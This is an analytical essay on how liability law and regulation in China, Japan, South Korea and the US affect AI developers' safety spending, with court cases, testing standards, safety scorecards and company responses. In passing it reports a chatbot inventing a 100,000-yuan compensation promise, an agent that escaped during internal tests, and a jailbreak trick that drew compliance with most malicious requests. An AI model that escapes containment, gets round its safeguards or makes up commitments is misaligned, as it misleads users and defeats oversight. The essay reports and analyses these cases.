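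Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that Si Yanli, an official at the court, defended the rule by saying that providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every answer. That is true of individual answers, but a provider can measure how often its model falsely accuses people of crimes and train it to do so less. The rule was also first developed for websites, where a false post stays in one place until someone deletes it, but a chatbot can repeat a falsehood in new words to another user, and the victim may never see it.

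*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court's newspaper, 人民法院报, reports that judges may still apply article 1197 of the Civil Code. That article makes an online service liable, even without notice, if it knew or should have known that a user was harming someone through it and did nothing. How much article 7 weakens deterrence will depend on how readily judges find that a provider should have known.

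Article 8 lets victims ask for an injunction before trial, which helps people whose faces appear in fake sexual videos. Like the Hamburg order against xAI, such an injunction stops one output and costs the provider little.

### Two chatbots that made things up

In June 2025, a user whom the court calls Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got false information about its campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's admissions information, the chatbot generated a reply that admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

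The court dismissed the claim. It held that a chatbot has no legal personality and that the company had not made the promise, according to a newspaper report by 黎 (2026), *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决*. It also held that the chatbot was a service, so Liang could not rely on strict product liability and had to prove fault. According to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the judges reasoned that generative AI has no single specific purpose, that nobody can practically test it against a quality standard, that its answers do not normally pose a high risk, and that the provider cannot properly foresee or control them.

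The judges then asked whether the company had strictly screened out illegal content, clearly warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy. They found that it had done all three, and neither side appealed.

This gives developers a clear standard, which American verdicts rarely do, but a low one. According to 黎, the accuracy duty requires the technical measures that are common in the industry. Suppose a developer already uses those measures, and a further $2 million precaution would prevent $4 million of harm. The developer owes nothing with or without the precaution, so taking it saves no money in court, however many victims sue. American judges can require more than common industry practice. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Learned Hand held that a whole industry may have been slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

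人民法院报 mentions, alongside the Hangzhou ruling, another case in which a Chinese court held a provider liable after its AI made a false criminal accusation. The type of harm probably explains part of the difference. Liang claimed a purely financial loss, which courts compensate only in limited circumstances, while the Civil Code protects reputation directly. Chinese developers therefore have more reason to prevent false accusations than false facts about universities, even though bad advice on applications, taxes or medicine may do users more harm in total.

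### Cars and free code

Strict liability still applies to products, and the Opinion includes rules on what counts as an AI product and when it is defective. Judges already have some experience with defect claims involving cars. In a case that Dai and colleagues describe, a buyer in Huaihua had relied on a dealer's claims about an electric car's automatic braking, which turned out to have substantial limits. Although the manual warned that the system could not replace the driver, the court found it unreasonably dangerous because it fell short of what consumers could reasonably expect.

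Driver-assistance systems often switch off about a second before a crash, which has let manufacturers argue that the driver was in control. According to the business reporter 刘 (2026), in *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, the Opinion makes that argument harder to make. If a defect and the driver's carelessness together cause an accident, the victim can claim from both the driver and the maker or seller. Courts can order whoever controls the car's data to hand over complete records of the event. Buyers can also sue over exaggerated claims about how well a car drives itself.

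The data rule should raise s, the share of claims that succeed, because victims rarely know what the software did. But Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told state television that each side, including the maker, pays only for its share of the responsibility, or half the loss if a court cannot determine the shares (央视新闻, *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026). If 60% of victims claimed, half of them proved a defect and the maker paid half the loss, r would be 0.15.

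Chinese regulators are moving faster than plaintiffs. They allowed trials of two car models with conditional self-driving in December 2025, and two months later proposed mandatory safety standards for automated driving, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect in January 2027. Under a draft traffic law that legislators began considering in August, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations while a self-driving system is on, but the driver would remain responsible if the car offers only driver assistance. That could tempt manufacturers to keep selling capable systems as driver assistance.

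The Opinion is more lenient toward people who offer open-source code modules for free. They may escape liability if they publicly explain the modules' functions and security risks, according to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). Shen argues that someone who gives software away cannot control what others do with it and should not have to pay for the consequences. But the developer controls the model before release, and for downloadable weights that is the only time it can prevent harm. The exemption rewards developers for disclosing risks they know about but gives them little reason to look for others.

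The rule appears among the articles on intellectual property and refers to code modules, so a court might not apply it to model weights that help someone injure a stranger. Most victims of a widely downloaded Chinese model may also live abroad, where the Opinion does not apply.

### Permission before release

In China, regulators put more pressure on developers before a chatbot's release than courts do afterwards. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

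Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They must also prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, as Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) notes.

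These tests seem to conflict with the Hangzhou court's view that generative AI is impractical to test against a quality standard. However, regulators test mostly for forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and for discrimination. Accuracy matters mainly for services with special safety needs, such as medical information. The pass marks also allow some failures. If 10,000 people a day ask a model questions it should refuse, a model with a 95% refusal rate still answers 500 of them.

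Chinese regulators can impose large losses on companies that break the rules. In 2021 the regulator had the apps of DiDi, a ride-hailing company, removed from app stores for about 18 months over its handling of personal data, and in 2022 it fined the company 8 billion yuan. If a developer earns 3 billion yuan a year from a chatbot and sees a 2% chance of a one-year suspension, its expected loss is 60 million yuan, about as much as 6,000 successful claims the size of Liang's.

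In China, AI developers' safety spending goes to the harms officials care about, and injured people have no direct way to add others. Political content is the highest priority, while ordinary bad advice and gradual harm to mental health rank much lower. In December 2025, however, the regulator proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require a human to take over when a user talks about suicide. American families have had to seek similar changes through individual lawsuits after their children died.

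The 2023 rules do not apply to companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. They would therefore not cover an agent that escaped during a company's internal tests, as OpenAI's did, though hacking remains illegal under other Chinese laws. The content tests also do little about a model that could help design a weapon unless the questions happen to elicit the dangerous answers.

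Chinese developers will probably spend heavily on filters, labels, record keeping and quick responses to complaints, because these protect their permission to operate. They will spend less on preventing errors that officials don't test for and victims don't report. Lawsuits should matter most for cars and robots, where strict liability applies. In June a judge in Hangzhou outlined "layered liability" for harm caused by AI robots, according to *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026).

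This prediction could change if prosecutors sued AI companies on the public's behalf. Dai and colleagues describe a food safety case in which prosecutors brought such a suit, and Guangdong's highest court ordered two defendants to pay the State Treasury and apologize in a newspaper. One suit of this kind can cover every victim, including those who would never claim, so it could raise r from near zero. The prediction would also change if regulators began testing for dangerous abilities as systematically as they test for forbidden speech.

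### Japan

Japan puts much less official pressure on developers than China does. Its AI law, in full effect since September 2025, mainly promotes research and use. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but the law has no fines. Japan's 1995 product liability law covers only movable goods, so it applies to a robot with faulty software but not to a chatbot on a website. People harmed by the chatbot must prove negligence.

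In April 2026 Japan's economy ministry published a guide to how existing civil liability rules apply to the use of AI (経済産業省, *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, 2026). The guide does not bind judges, but it could encourage settlements, as the Tokyo judges' formulas did for traffic accidents. The effect would probably be weaker, because AI accidents vary more than car crashes and their victims are less likely to face an insured defendant.

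Japanese courts have remained lenient about proof of defects since the Matsushita television case. In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a mobile phone burned someone sitting at a heated table. In 2010 a High Court inferred a defect from the overheating, though the victim could not explain what had gone wrong inside the phone. Another court did the same in 2020 for a fire that began in an air conditioner. A person injured by an AI-controlled appliance could benefit from the same reasoning.

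The main weakness of product liability in Japan is that few people bring claims. Yamada and colleagues know of only one Supreme Court ruling that interprets product liability in substance, a 2013 decision in favor of a lung cancer drug's maker, which was a client of their firm. Japan's collective procedure for consumers excludes claims under the product liability law and mostly limits recovery to the price paid. If customers of a ¥3,000 AI service each lost ¥50,000 because of the same mistake, and all of them joined and won back the price, they would recover about 6% of their losses (r ≈ 0.06).

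Lawsuits will probably have almost no effect on how safe developers make their models for Japan. Reputation will matter more, as will the demands of large Japanese companies that buy AI and do not want to explain a failure to their own customers. Lawsuits could start to matter if legislators extended strict liability to software, as the EU has, and opened the collective procedure to injury claims. Extending strict liability alone would probably bring few extra suits, as happened with the stricter rule of 1995.

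### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

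The largest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer would not spend $2 million on a precaution just to avoid that fine, even if the fine were certain. The Act may still improve safety by requiring companies to look for risks that the prospect of lawsuits can give them a reason to ignore. The country's privacy regulator has more power. After it intervened in February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea for about two months.

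South Korea's product liability law, like Japan's, covers movable goods but not software supplied online. It is tougher than Japan's on the goods it does cover, because since 2018 courts have been able to award up to three times the loss when a maker knew of a defect, did nothing and someone suffered serious harm. If 10% of victims claimed and won, triple damages would raise r, the ratio of expected damages to harm, from 0.1 to 0.3.

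South Korean legislators added the triple-damages rule after one of the country's worst consumer disasters. Companies sold disinfectants for household humidifiers from 1994 until 2011, when officials linked the products to fatal lung damage. The government has since recognized more than 5,000 victims. Neither regulators nor the threat of lawsuits stopped the sales sooner, partly because families did not know what had made their relatives ill. Triple damages do not help victims identify the cause of their harm, and harm from AI can be just as hard to trace.

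In South Korea, the largest developers will probably produce documentation and risk assessments but spend little more on safety. They would spend more if officials used the risk assessments to order changes, or if legislators let people harmed by software claim triple damages and bring class actions. South Korea has long limited class actions to securities cases, so people harmed by the same chatbot would mostly have to sue one by one or join as named plaintiffs.

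## What AI developers have changed so far

American lawsuits will probably lead AI developers to take better care of teenagers and people in crisis, but do much less to make them guard against disasters or dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Chinese and European courts will probably have little effect on either kind of precaution. Developers' conduct since October 2024, when families began suing over chatbots, is a first test of these predictions. The test is rough because the large developers do not publish what they spend on safety.

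### Measuring safety investment

Outsiders must estimate safety investment from what companies disclose. Headcount is the simplest figure, but it can mislead. If a developer doubles its safety staff from 100 to 200 while its technical staff grows from 1,000 to 4,000, the safety share falls from 10% to 5%. Job titles are also unreliable, because an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

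In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Because the promised amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company secured more, falling to 2% if the total grew tenfold. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received even the original amount. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

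Pre-release tests show real effort only if a bad result would change what the developer does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI has no procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions. Results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, so a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe.

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A company can easily rewrite its framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's grade for its framework nevertheless rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- in July 2026, perhaps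 because the document had become more detailed.

Delaying a release sets a developer back more than publishing a document does, because rivals can use the time to catch up. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was delayed for safety or was simply late.

### Scorecards by home country

For the July index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 measures, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table shows each company's overall score and its grades in two of the six areas. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use, while "risk assessment" mainly covers tests for dangerous abilities.

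| Developer | Home country | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with an American owner | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D- |
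| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, which is the order the argument about tort systems predicts. But Anthropic and xAI are subject to the same courts, and the gap between them is about twice the gap between the two national averages, so American tort law doesn't explain why Anthropic is more careful than xAI.

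The grades for current harms fit the argument less well, because Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI in the area closest to the injuries people sue over. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. One would expect both results if Chinese developers mainly respond to officials, who test chatbots for harmful content but not systematically for dangerous abilities. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation.

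The scores also partly measure openness, because the institute relies mostly on public information. A careful but secretive company would therefore score badly. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire have the five highest scores. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it.

Between the two editions, lawsuits against American developers multiplied, but only Meta's overall grade rose. The grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek slipped. The institute had added measures for incidents and military use, which may explain part of the decline.

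None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by June, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The best-known Chinese framework, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models and found none past a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

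Test results for individual Chinese models conflict. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that its R1 model, without extra filters, was about as safe as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Later that month a US government testing center reported that a newer R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

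An independent tracker of AI agents found large differences in safety between leading models, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Chinese developers publish their weights more often than the leading American developers do, so differences between countries may actually reflect differences in release policy.

### Product changes after the suits

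Changes to particular products are better evidence than grades, because their dates can be set beside the lawsuits.

| Date | Lawsuits and other pressure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI, and national newspapers report her son's death | Character.AI adds a pop-up with a suicide hotline and promises stricter limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
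| August to September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI promises parental controls and launches them |
| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and Character.AI settles with several families | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages |

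OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them 34 days later. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but *The New York Times* also published a long article about Adam Raine's death on the day the family sued. The thousands of messages between Adam and ChatGPT that the family used as evidence also made the story so disturbing. Lawsuits may improve safety mainly by creating bad publicity, as John Graham found with cars.

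Meta changed its chatbots after bad publicity, without facing a comparable lawsuit. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an inquiry the next day, and about two weeks later Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm or suicide with them. Meta may have feared being sued next, but pressure from the press and politicians was enough to start the change.

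OpenAI was also under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. They wrote to OpenAI in early September 2025 about the deaths of young users. OpenAI probably had more to gain from satisfying them than it stood to lose in the Raines' suit.

The strongest evidence that lawsuits have changed developers' behavior is Character.AI's decision to stop minors from chatting freely with its characters. The decision came a year after Garcia sued, sixteen days after California's governor signed the new law and one day after senators introduced their bill. The California law requires a procedure for users who talk about suicide and regular break reminders for minors, but it does not ban the chats. The senators' bill would have banned them but had not passed. The company went further than any law required while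 several families were suing it. By its own count, minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the decision cost it little revenue.

Like DuPont, which stopped supplying implant makers, Character.AI found it easier to withdraw than to make the product safe. Here the withdrawal probably did protect people, provided that the teenagers did not move to a less careful competitor. The company announced it more than two months before settling, when no jury had yet ruled on a chatbot death. Stan compares the AI suits to those against tobacco companies in the 1990s, which ended in settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars. AI companies changed their products long before facing liabilities of that size, which supports premise 2, although fear of bad publicity could have led to the same changes.

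The changes may prevent fewer injuries than they seem to. If 10% of families set up parental controls and the controls prevent half of the harm in those families, total harm falls by only 5%. A teenager could also avoid the controls by claiming to be an adult, which is why OpenAI's age estimates matter. OpenAI made the controls available worldwide, so American lawsuits may have protected children in countries where nobody sued. The company introduced age estimates later in the EU, citing regional requirements.

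### Anthropic's training delay

The clearest recent investment in reducing catastrophic risk had no obvious connection to a lawsuit. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that more than 100 technical employees have moved from work on more capable models to alignment projects, which aim to make models behave as intended.

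Amodei said the six-week delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Liability would have been a weak reason for the delay. At the rate in the earlier disaster example, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion. If it cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, expected harm to society would fall by $5 billion, but Anthropic's expected liability would fall by at most $875 million.

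Anthropic had other reasons to delay. Better security protects an asset that competitors would like to steal. The essay announcing the delay also proposed principles for AI legislation, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as the sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. A company that asks legislators to slow everyone down is more persuasive if it has slowed down itself. The delay may also cost Anthropic less than six weeks of sales, because it can continue research on smaller models, which may speed up the training run later.

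The announcement surprised at least some close readers of Anthropic's plans. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, judging by its prospectus, Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### What Anthropic tells investors about liability

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes a company that must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) reports that the company's existing policies also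 "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The cash would cover 1.3% of a $10 trillion disaster. If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers would also claim part of what was left.

The filing also lists ordinary legal costs, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. These include an FTC demand for information, promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay for. Authors had sued over pirated books, and the settlement came to about $3,000 a book. They benefited from copyright law's minimum award for each work and from a single class action covering roughly 500,000 works, and few people harmed by a chatbot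 have either advantage.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that the company warns investors this could weaken its competitive position. Anthropic thus presents safety to shareholders partly as a cost, as expected from the maker's sum.

A long list of risks is not evidence of safety investment, however. Under American law, shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. General Motors' lawyer Babcock described a similar response to liability in car companies, which improved their documents but not necessarily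 their products.

### What a sound study would need

To find out whether liability makes AI safer, a researcher would need a change in the law that affects some developers but not other, similar ones. Suppose the affected developers raised the safety share of their computing power from 4% to 7%, while the unaffected ones raised theirs from 3% to 5%. The law's effect would be the first group's three-point increase minus the second group's two-point increase, or one percentage point.

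The EU's new product liability directive could help test whether liability affects safety investment, since developers have different shares of their users in Europe. But it takes effect four months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so the courts' influence would be hard to separate from the regulator's. A change in one American state's law would affect developers too little for such a test, as in the tort reform studies.

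A federal law might better test whether liability affects safety spending if it blocked suits over other people's misuse of a model but left users free to sue over their own injuries, as the White House's proposal might. Each developer would then face less liability for misuse and the same liability for users' injuries. If its spending on preventing misuse fell compared with its spending on protecting users, the change in liability would be the likely cause. This test resembles the comparison of medical devices before and after *Riegel*, and it avoids comparing Anthropic with xAI.

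The spending data are harder to find because AI has nothing like the FDA records that Galasso and Luo used. A researcher would need records of each project's staff time, computing power and test results, including failed tests, from before and after the change in the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to report spending figures. The EU's AI Office could give researchers confidential access to the internal documents it obtains.

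There are also very few frontier developers. Researchers could get more data from each by recording which safeguards it offers in which country and when. Tracking 20 safeguards in 30 countries at nine companies would give 5,400 observations instead of nine, though the same nine groups of managers would still make all the decisions.
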